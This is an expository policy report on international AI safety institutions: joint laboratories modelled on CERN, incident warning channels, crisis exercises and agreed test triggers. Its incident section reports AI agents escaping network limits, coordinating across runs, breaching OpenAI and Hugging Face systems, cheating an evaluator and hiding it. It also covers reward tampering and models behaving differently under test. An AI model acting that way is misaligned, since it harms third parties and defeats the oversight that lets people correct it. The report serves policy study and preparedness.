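Under the proposal, the laboratory would publish its safety findings, while member states could own or cheaply license discoveries with commercial value. It may be hard to tell safety findings from commercial discoveries, as it was with training models on people's ratings. Companies would also want a say over publication, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's assessment. A laboratory that relies on companies for its models should agree with them on what it may publish before it receives any models.

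### What carries over from CERN

Ho and colleagues modelled their laboratory on CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954 because none of them could keep up with American physics alone. Each member pays in proportion to its national income, and the founding convention capped any one member's share at a quarter. Together, the members contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available. CERN employs fewer than 3,000 people, but more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines, and most of them keep their jobs at universities.

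The funding formula would suit an AI laboratory well. In the example of two states and four research programmes, each state did best if the other paid. A formula settles the shares in advance, so governments only have to agree on the total. It would also have given the Alignment Project a steadier income than voluntary pledges. But the United States and China would owe the most, even though they have the strongest AI industries and so need a joint laboratory least.

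CERN's steady income lets it plan decades ahead. CERN estimates that its proposed next collider, in a 91-kilometre ring, will cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, most of which it would pay from its regular budget. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 and is still the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. An AI laboratory could not spread its costs over decades in this way, because AI chips fall behind within a few years and the laboratory would have to keep buying new ones.

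Critics also say that big joint laboratories are slow. The Large Hadron Collider took almost 14 years from approval to its first beam. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the other model for the AI Safety Project. Its partners signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. Much of that delay comes from using parts from many countries to build a machine that nobody has built before. An AI laboratory could rent computers and start within months. It would still be slow if twenty governments had to approve every large purchase, so its director would need the authority to spend money and hire people.

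Politics can also interrupt cooperation on harmless physics. CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER is a more hopeful example, because the United States, China and Russia have kept building the reactor together throughout the war.

CERN's openness is the hardest feature to copy. Announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 did not harm any company's business or help terrorists build a weapon. AI researchers might discover a cheaper way to train models, which would be worth billions, or a way around safeguards that a criminal could use the same day. They would need reviewers to decide what to publish immediately, what to withhold until developers had fixed a problem, and what to keep secret. A ban on military work would also be hard to apply, because an AI model that finds flaws in software is useful to an army whatever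 its builders intended.

### European plans for a "CERN for AI"

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN (The Next Web, 2024). That September the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a full laboratory in *CERN for AI*, which recommends spending €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing power. The laboratory's main task would be to solve the scientific problem of making AI trustworthy, by pursuing several approaches at once. The think tank acknowledged that this was only "a high level proposal". Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) followed it with an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*.

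The plan would cost about eight times as much per year as CERN. Over three years, it would cost roughly a thousand times as much as the whole Alignment Project.

European leaders have so far put more effort into data centres than into a laboratory. "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva," von der Leyen told the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* describes the resulting programme, InvestAI, as a €200 billion effort that includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU opened a €30 billion call for up to seven of them in July 2026, with only about €1 billion committed. The gigafactories will still use American chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that Switzerland,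 which hosts CERN, may have only a limited part in the European effort because it is outside the EU.

*The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives are far too weak and calls for a single European research centre. The complaint is reasonable from a safety point of view too, because a data centre supplies computing power, but somebody still has to decide to use it for safety research.

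On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, private partners including the chipmaker AMD have committed €800 million over five years. The countries plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

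EFAI will be small beside the leading companies. Its yearly computing time is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, while the American company xAI had about 200,000 in a single cluster in 2025. A year of EFAI's computing time would be enough to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, about three times. If an hour on a GPU costs €2, the computing time is worth €200 million a year. Together with the private money, that makes €360 million, about a thirtieth of what the think tank wanted to spend each year.

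The founders want EFAI to look beyond today's large language models, so they apparently don't mean to win by spending more. This approach may be the best reply to critics who fear that a public laboratory would be one more competitor in the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team can make disaster more likely, especially if cutting corners matters more than skill. A public laboratory that built the same kind of models as the companies would either keep up with them and add to the pressure to hurry, or fall behind and study the dangers of older models. A laboratory that found a safer way to build AI could be useful without leading the race, as long as companies adopted the method.

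It is less clear that EFAI will look for one. The governments justify EFAI mainly by competitiveness, scientific leadership and technological sovereignty, and a laboratory with those aims has little reason to give up speed for safety. They have also promised open science, which is fairly safe while EFAI is behind the leading companies. If EFAI overtook them, publishing its best model could be dangerous and irreversible. The founders should decide before then which test results would stop them from publishing a model.

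### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose ending the AI race by permitting only one institution in the world, MAGIC, to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. MAGIC's member states would support it jointly, share the benefits fairly and impose a moratorium on all other advanced development, though companies could still make narrow AI. The paper does not discuss whether governments would agree to this or which laws would enforce it.

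A related proposal, *Taking control* (2023), describes security arrangements for MAGIC. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Testers would regularly look for weaknesses. A worldwide cap on computing power would stop others from building rival systems, so MAGIC could study how to control powerful AI without rushing. It would develop new systems only after world leaders and AI experts had judged this safe.

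If the moratorium held, slowness would no longer be a drawback, but the moratorium would become harder to enforce every year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $300 million to train today would cost $300,000 in six years. Some of the saving comes from cheaper chips and some from better methods. As methods improved, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would eventually restrict businesses and scientists who had no interest in building advanced AI.

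The exemption for narrow AI leaves another gap. Many of the AI tools that biologists use are narrow, and a world with a single AGI laboratory would still need safeguards against their misuse.

MAGIC would be a single target for thieves, but its members would have only one laboratory to defend, whereas several companies now have to protect their own models. The isolated network would help until MAGIC began to share the benefits. Ho and colleagues point out that a widely used model is hard to protect from imitation, so rivals could learn from every service that MAGIC offered to the public.

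A monopoly on advanced AI would also concentrate enormous power. Defenders can reply that a few companies already have much of this power, and that *Taking control* promises democratic oversight instead. How democratic that oversight would be depends on the voting rules. If the United States and China each had a veto, the other members would have little influence, but neither country is likely to join if it can be outvoted on something so important.

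Technical measures could help a little. MAGIC could encrypt its most powerful model and divide the key among seven members so that any five could unlock it. No four members could seize the model, and any three could keep it locked. But once the model was running, the staff who operated it would have an unlocked copy, so the members would still have to trust them.

Governments discussed a similar monopoly for nuclear energy in 1946. The United States proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two never agreed. MAGIC would face the same argument about who goes first. Companies would have to delete their unreleased models or hand them over, and their governments would have to trust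 that rival countries had not hidden any.

Ho and colleagues describe a less drastic institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would give its members access to advanced AI without forbidding anyone else to build it. It could develop its own systems or buy access from existing companies, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug makers. Members could use the systems to fix weaknesses in their electricity grids, for example, or to study threats before they became widespread. One proposed framework convention on AI also includes a joint laboratory.

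Access could also be a reward for accepting safety rules, which would give countries without leading AI companies a reason to join. But the systems best able to find and repair weaknesses would be dangerous if misused, so Ho and colleagues say the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for attacks, and those may be the states whose agreement matters most.

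## Incident studies, warning channels and crisis exercises

A warning about an AI system that is doing damage may have to reach another country within hours, whereas laboratory research can take years. Somebody has to notice the first sign and report it, because even the best emergency plan is useless if the company that sees the sign tells nobody. Experts then have to work out what happened, governments have to alert one another, and officials have to respond in a way they have practised.

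### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for hacking ability got past limits on their network access, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published that September.

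OpenAI did not notice for days that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents were responsible on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

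The known damage was small. Scientific American reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models. An expert interviewed by the magazine thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. Hugging Face was willing to talk about the intrusion and had engineers who could recognise it, whereas a small hospital might have missed it entirely.

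Some rules now set deadlines for developers to report incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's code of practice allows two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to notice one. The OECD's incident database draws on news stories, so it is useful for counting incidents but too late to warn anyone.

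National reporting rules also leave a gap when the victim is abroad. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, again during training and evaluation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A rule requiring OpenAI to notify an American agency would not by itself have ensured that the Australian government was notified.

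### What the UN panel found

The panel released its brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's confirmation, which is quick for an international assessment but far too slow for an alert. Its members used disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and earlier research. OpenAI had engaged METR, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review covered specific questions and was not a full search for the root cause.

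*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief. In it, Yoshua Bengio argues that the three conditions for a loss of control have now occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

The panel draws the immediate lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one that current training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. An agent may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, or even to interfere with the scoring, which they call reward tampering. More capable agents are better at finding such loopholes and hiding that they have used them.

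The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It also did not find the outcome reassuring, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. This restraint seems right. The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but estimating how often they do would require a count of all the comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. In keeping with its mandate, the panel made no recommendations and reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity.

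### Technical puzzle or corporate failure

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a corporate failure as a technical puzzle. They argue that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, which made harmful shortcuts the logical choice. They ask why the panel picked a case about agents, when the ordinary questions are who built the system and what incentive the builder had to secure it. They prefer legal liability, which they argue gives governments grounds to act without settling the dispute about extinction.

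Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but writes elsewhere that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues regard an agent's written reasoning as plausible text, not evidence of intent.

The brief does address the company's conduct. Its note about language attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the panel discusses civil liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and of dealing with losses too large for one firm to pay. The complaint about proportion is stronger, since Tucker and colleagues find that most of the discussion concerns alignment and technical controls.

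The panel could hardly have studied OpenAI's management thoroughly with the evidence it had. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators could question NASA's managers and read their emails. They concluded that the agency's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the wing. Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable access, and a panel that relies on published disclosures will tend to learn more about the agents than about the people who approved the test.

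The two explanations are also more compatible than the critics suggest. If a developer rewards the wrong thing and the agent learns to break rules for the reward, the developer has made a mistake and the agent has a goal nobody wanted. Better network security might have contained these agents, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. Liability would give companies a reason to work on both problems, but it mostly takes effect after the harm, and a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay for the damage. The argument about intention matters less for warning, because if certain phrases in an agent's reasoning regularly come before rule-breaking, a monitor can use them as an alarm whatever they mean.

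### Why countries need one another's incidents

The panel's most important point for joint preparation is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A short calculation shows how much difference pooling could make. Suppose a new kind of failure occurs ten times a year around the world, at random and equally often in ten countries, and that analysts need three cases before they recognise it as a pattern. A country that expects one case a year has a chance of seeing at least three of

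1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8%.

There is a 43% chance that none of the ten countries would see at least three cases that year. If they pooled their reports, they would expect ten cases and have a 99.7% chance of seeing at least three.

Real incidents would be less evenly spread, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Those two countries would gain less from pooling than the calculation implies. They would still gain something, because the victims of an American AI agent may be in Australia, and the developer and the victim may each hold only part of the logs needed to explain an attack. Pooling also works only if everyone describes incidents in the same way. If reports use different formats and some omit the model's name, related incidents may look unrelated.

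### The American–Chinese channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet issued after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The fact sheet also announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence and says the next exchange "will occur by November 2026".

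The exchange in November would be the second. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first had taken place as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials meet often, which should help keep AI on the agenda. But few of them are experts on AI, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to continue the dialogue and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

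The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest description in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text that the Treasury released. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel through which either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) links this work to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these areas. They are therefore best read as what Washington hoped to discuss.

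There is no public sign that a separate November round took place. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, the governments had still not announced a date for one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel. Bessent's description of the outcome, as carried by AsiaOne, was about human involvement in military decisions.

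The presidents' conversation may have counted as the exchange. The Korea Times had expected in September that it would. If it did, the two governments met their deadline, but a few minutes between heads of state cannot replace a session in which engineers compare testing methods. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The Shenzhen summit also produced little detail about what was agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. At the summit, Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). An alert channel is compatible with that position because it doesn't require anyone to restrict a model. This may be why the two governments could agree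 on one.

### What an alert still lacks

When the agreement came out, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not publicly settled these questions or said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

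| Not yet defined in public | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Which incidents call for an alert | Each side reports almost nothing, or so much that nobody reads it |
| Who staffs the channel | A message arrives at night and waits for someone who understands it |
| What the sender must do next | The sender gives a warning but leaves the system running |
| What the receiver must do next | The sender hears nothing and cannot tell whether anyone is acting |
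| How companies supply the information | The government has nothing to pass on because the developer has not told it |

Earlier hotlines show that a crisis line depends on staffing and on both sides' commitment to answer. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington and be ready for the president to read. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter line the next year. Operators tested it every hour by sending each other passages from writers such as Shakespeare and Chekhov, to confirm that it worked and that somebody was at the other end. The American and Chinese armed forces have had telephone links for years, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

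An AI alert would also be hard to believe. If American officials told Beijing that an American company's AI agent had accidentally got into a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might suspect a cover story, since the officials might say the same thing if American spies had been caught. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Existing tensions add to the difficulty, as Bessent was already complaining about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

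The sender could make the warning more credible by including details the receiver can check, such as the addresses the agent was using and the time the company would shut it down. If the activity stopped at that minute, the Chinese engineers would have good evidence that the company controlled the agent. That would let them start repairs, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident. These details would also reveal very little about how the model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that gives away no sensitive details.

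### How asteroid warnings work

Governments already have a complete warning system for one kind of catastrophe, asteroid impacts. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the blast injured about 1,500 people. Later that year the UN General Assembly endorsed two new groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network links the observatories and institutes that find asteroids and calculate their orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that might have to deflect one.

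The two groups use thresholds that combine the size of the asteroid, the chance that it will hit the Earth and the time left.

| Minimum size | Chance of impact | Time to impact | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Above 1% | Any | The warning network issues an alert |
| 20 m | Above 10% | Within 20 years | Governments should start preparing on the ground |
| 50 m | Above 1% | Within 50 years | Space agencies should start planning possible missions |

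Mission planning begins at a lower probability than preparation on the ground, because a spacecraft takes years to build and an evacuation can be organized later. Reaching a threshold starts only a limited piece of work, so a 1% chance does not oblige anyone to launch a spacecraft.

Asteroid 2024 YR4, which Narayanan and Kapoor use in their argument about speculative risks, tested this system in early 2025. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. Their estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% on 27 January. Two days later the warning network issued its alert, which the UN's office for outer space could pass on to governments.

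The space agencies met in Vienna in early February. They recommended more observations and did not yet propose a mission. The chance of an impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, well below the 10% threshold for preparations on the ground. Within a week it had fallen to about 0.004%. The alarm lasted two months from discovery to dismissal.

The rise before the fall looked alarming, but it is what usually happens with a near miss. At first, astronomers know the orbit only roughly, so the places where the asteroid could be on the critical date form a long, narrow strip. If the strip crosses the Earth, and every point along it is equally likely, the chance of impact is roughly the Earth's diameter divided by the strip's length *L*:

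chance ≈ 12,700 km / *L*.

When the strip's length, *L*, is 1.27 million kilometres, the chance of impact is 1%. More observations shorten the strip, and if the Earth is still inside when *L* reaches 410,000 kilometres, the chance is 3.1%. A further observation then rules out the part of the strip that contains the Earth, and the chance drops almost to zero.

A threshold of 1% therefore produces mostly false alarms, as everyone involved knows. The agencies accept this because the first responses take little effort. They had also agreed on the numbers years before, so nobody had to argue in January about whether a 1% chance was worth mentioning. However, the thresholds covered only the Earth, and for a time astronomers gave the asteroid about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, which could produce debris that endangers satellites.

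### Why AI has no such number

Astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from measured positions and well-tested equations. In February 2025 American calculations peaked at 3.1% and European ones at 2.8%. Estimates for AI rest only on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A rule that required an alert at 1% would have triggered one long ago if it used the worried group's estimate, but might never do so if it used the sceptics'.

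Anyone with a good enough telescope can observe an asteroid, and observatories publish its position for others to check, but an AI developer controls the means of examining its model. Unlike an asteroid, a model may also change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested. The scale of harm from AI is also harder to judge. An asteroid's size gives a fair idea of its energy, but the same AI agent could be harmless in one network and disastrous in another.

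Governments could instead base AI alerts on events, as the World Health Organization (WHO) does for disease outbreaks. A government that finds a worrying outbreak asks whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

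For AI, the questions might be whether a system acted outside the area its operators allowed, whether it concealed what it did, whether it reached anyone else's computers, and whether the operators failed to stop it within an hour of noticing. On the panel's account, the answer to at least the first three is yes for the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A rule requiring an alert after any two yes answers would therefore have applied, without anyone having to estimate the chance of catastrophe. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, but the governments could adjust it after a few drills.

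An alert system needs sources outside the government that is supposed to send the alert, because even clear questions may not get honest answers. At the end of 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website. It had to ask the Chinese government for confirmation, and received information on 3 January. Any observatory could provide the outside warning about an asteroid, and for AI it might come from the victims, as it did in July 2026.

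### Plans for the first hours

The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety made emergency preparedness the first of their recommendations. They wanted each country to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. Developers would register their models and report incidents, and the authorities would draw up contingency plans and set "tripwires", warning levels that call for a response. Over time, countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The statement is only a few paragraphs long and does not specify who would do what when a crisis begins.

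A 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues divides the response to a loss of control into detecting it, escalating it to people with the authority to act, and containing the damage. Each step depends on preparation. Developers and governments need to agree beforehand on which signs count as a loss of control, or an engineer may treat the first sign as an ordinary bug. They also need to agree on who alerts whom. Companies need to know how they would shut a system down, including any copies running on other people's computers.

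Containment gets much harder once a system has spread. In 2025 another RAND researcher, Michael Vermeer, examined three last-resort measures: destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing other software to hunt the system or crowd it out. All three could do great damage and none was sure to work, and no single government could shut down the whole internet. The danger and uncertainty of these measures are the best argument for funding detection.

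### Rehearsing the response

The nuclear industry has the most developed multinational exercises. In June 2025 more than 75 countries took part in an International Atomic Energy Agency exercise that simulated an accident at the Cernavodă power plant in Romania. It ran for more than 36 hours, long enough for staff to hand over between shifts. Countries had to exchange information, decide how to protect their citizens and avoid contradicting one another in public. The agency also runs much shorter drills to check whether each country's contact point answers promptly.

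The participants knew what a reactor accident looks like and which treaties applied. Asteroid exercises are closer to what an AI exercise would involve, because the players face something no government has ever had to handle. In April 2024 NASA brought nearly 100 people, including representatives of other countries' space agencies, to a laboratory in Maryland. In the scenario, a newly found asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years, and nobody could observe it for seven months because it had passed behind the Sun.

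The players had more trouble with the decisions than with the science. Some wanted to start work on a spacecraft at once, but one expected Congress to tell them to wait. The organisers concluded that governments had not worked out how they would decide or how much risk they would accept, and that space agencies were not ready to launch a mission quickly. Better telescopes would not have revealed these problems. Officials could have similar trouble with AI if, for example, they had to choose between shutting down a cloud service that hospitals use and leaving a rogue agent running on it.

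Astronomers also rehearse with real objects. In the winter of 2020–21, more than 100 people from 18 countries pretended not to know about Apophis, a large asteroid that was passing the Earth, to see how quickly they would find it again and work out the danger. This tests detection much better than a discussion around a table. An AI institute could similarly run a harmless agent on a partner's network, with permission, and see how long the staff took to notice it.

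Exercises about AI have been more modest. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran two in 2024. The second, in San Francisco, dealt with an AI security incident in the financial sector and had about 150 participants, some from foreign governments and international bodies. It contributed to a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and governments can share information about such incidents. The exercise was useful, but the participants were on friendly terms, and it dealt with an attack on an AI system rather than a system out of control.

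RAND has run tabletop exercises on scenarios closer to a loss of control, in which participants play senior American officials during a wave of deadly cyberattacks that AI may have caused. Their response depends largely on who or what they think is responsible. Officials who blame a foreign government consider retaliation, while those who blame a runaway AI system want that government's help. Officials who wrongly blame a government could threaten the country best able to help stop the attacks.

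An exercise between the United States and China could start with this problem. The organisers might tell the Chinese team that an agent running on American computers had disrupted a hospital network, and tell the American team only that a company had lost track of one of its agents. Neither team would know whether a criminal, a spy or a mistake had caused the incident. They would have to find out through the new channel, without revealing how any model works. The organisers should sometimes use a false alarm, since most real alarms will probably be false.

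A crisis game would force the two governments to choose who answers the warning line and to write down what those people may say. It cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis, and officials may promise more openness in a game than they would allow when a company's secrets were at stake. Before doing any of this, the governments could send a daily test message and time the reply.

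## Turning findings into agreed action

Governments can know about a danger for decades without doing much about it. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. A scientific finding doesn't settle who should pay to deal with the danger, so each new finding starts another negotiation. Those who expect to lose have a reason to dispute the evidence. If testers found that one American company's model could help an amateur make a virus, the company, its investors and possibly its government would look for faults in the test.

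A trigger is a finding that states agree in advance will start a particular action. It is meant to settle this argument early. States negotiate the rule before they know whose model it will affect, so each has some reason to make it fair. That reason weakens as one country pulls ahead, because everyone can then guess whose model will reach the trigger first.

Triggers also give states an exact target, and having one helped the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments to cooperate. But those students automatically lost money if they fell short, whereas a state that ignores a trigger faces a penalty only if other states impose one.

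### From a test result to a promise

Suppose the United States, China and Britain agree on a trigger for help with biological weapons. Testers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and give them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a virus. Half of them may use the model, with its safeguards off, and the others may use only the internet. The trigger is a doubling of the success rate. If an American model reaches it, the three governments have promised the following:

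| State | Promised action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stop the company from releasing the model until testers can no longer get the dangerous help from it | 2 days |
| China | Run the same trial on its own leading models and hold back any that reach the trigger | 4 months |
| Britain | Check the American trial's records and publish whether the result stands | 2 weeks |
| All three | Make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen every order | 1 month |

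If 20 of the 100 people with the internet succeed and 44 of the 100 people with the model succeed, the ratio is 2.2 and the agreed actions begin.

A less clear result would be open to dispute. If 34 people with the model succeed, the ratio is 1.7, but with groups this small the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.7. American officials could say that the model had not reached the trigger, and Chinese officials could reply that it might well have. Even if the model really doubled the success rate, the measured ratio would be below two about half the time.

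The states could agree to act unless the trial rules out a doubling. They would then rarely miss a dangerous model, but a model that gave no help would lead them to act in roughly three trials out of ten. With 400 people in each group, this false alarm would happen in about one trial in 600. A trial with 800 volunteers is expensive, but a company would probably lose far more if it had to hold back a harmless model.

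Delay is another way to fail. If the trial takes four months and the three parliaments need another six to pass a law on DNA screening, a downloadable model with the same ability may be available first. Governments would have to pass the law in advance and let the test result bring it into force. They would also have to set the trigger below the level they consider dangerous. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *L* months, the trigger should be no higher than

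trigger = danger level / 2^(*L*/*d*).

For example, suppose governments need a year to prepare and think agents would become dangerous once they could complete software tasks that take a person 160 hours. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, the trigger for preparing should be 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, a trigger of 49 hours is low enough.

States may also break their promises. The American government might decide that the country would lose its lead by holding the model back, or China might run the trial and hide the result. A company could avoid testing a model it expected to fail. A partial remedy is to make the promises conditional, so that the American company may go ahead if China has not reported its own results within four months. That limits what the United States can lose by keeping its word, but it also lets either government end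 the restraint by doing nothing. Catching a hidden violation depends on the verification research that rivals could do together.

Triggers are easier to accept if the first responses are mild. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 was not. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that it lasted 18 days. In the example, a ratio of 1.5 could start the DNA screening and a ratio of 2 could delay the release, so officials could act before they had to stop a product.

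### How states agreed to protect the ozone layer

States have acted together on uncertain science before. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to this layer and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

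The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but talks on a worldwide limit stalled, with each side proposing the limit that would cost it least. The Americans, Canadians and Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban the sprays, which they had largely done already. The European Community offered a cap on CFC factory capacity, and its own factories had plenty of unused capacity.

States settled for a treaty about research, the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. They promised to study the ozone layer, the effects of losing it and possible substitutes for CFCs, and to share their data. They accepted no limit on any chemical, but they agreed to keep negotiating one and hoped to finish in 1987.

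Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had marked them as probable errors. For the next two years scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the hole.

On 16 September 1987, before the answer was known, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Developing countries had ten extra years. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states that together used two-thirds of the world's supply had ratified it, so no state had to make cuts while most of its competitors did nothing. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from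 countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

The evidence came soon after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown aircraft into the ozone hole announced that ozone was scarce exactly where a chlorine compound was abundant. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, though by less. Within two weeks Du Pont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it would stop making them.

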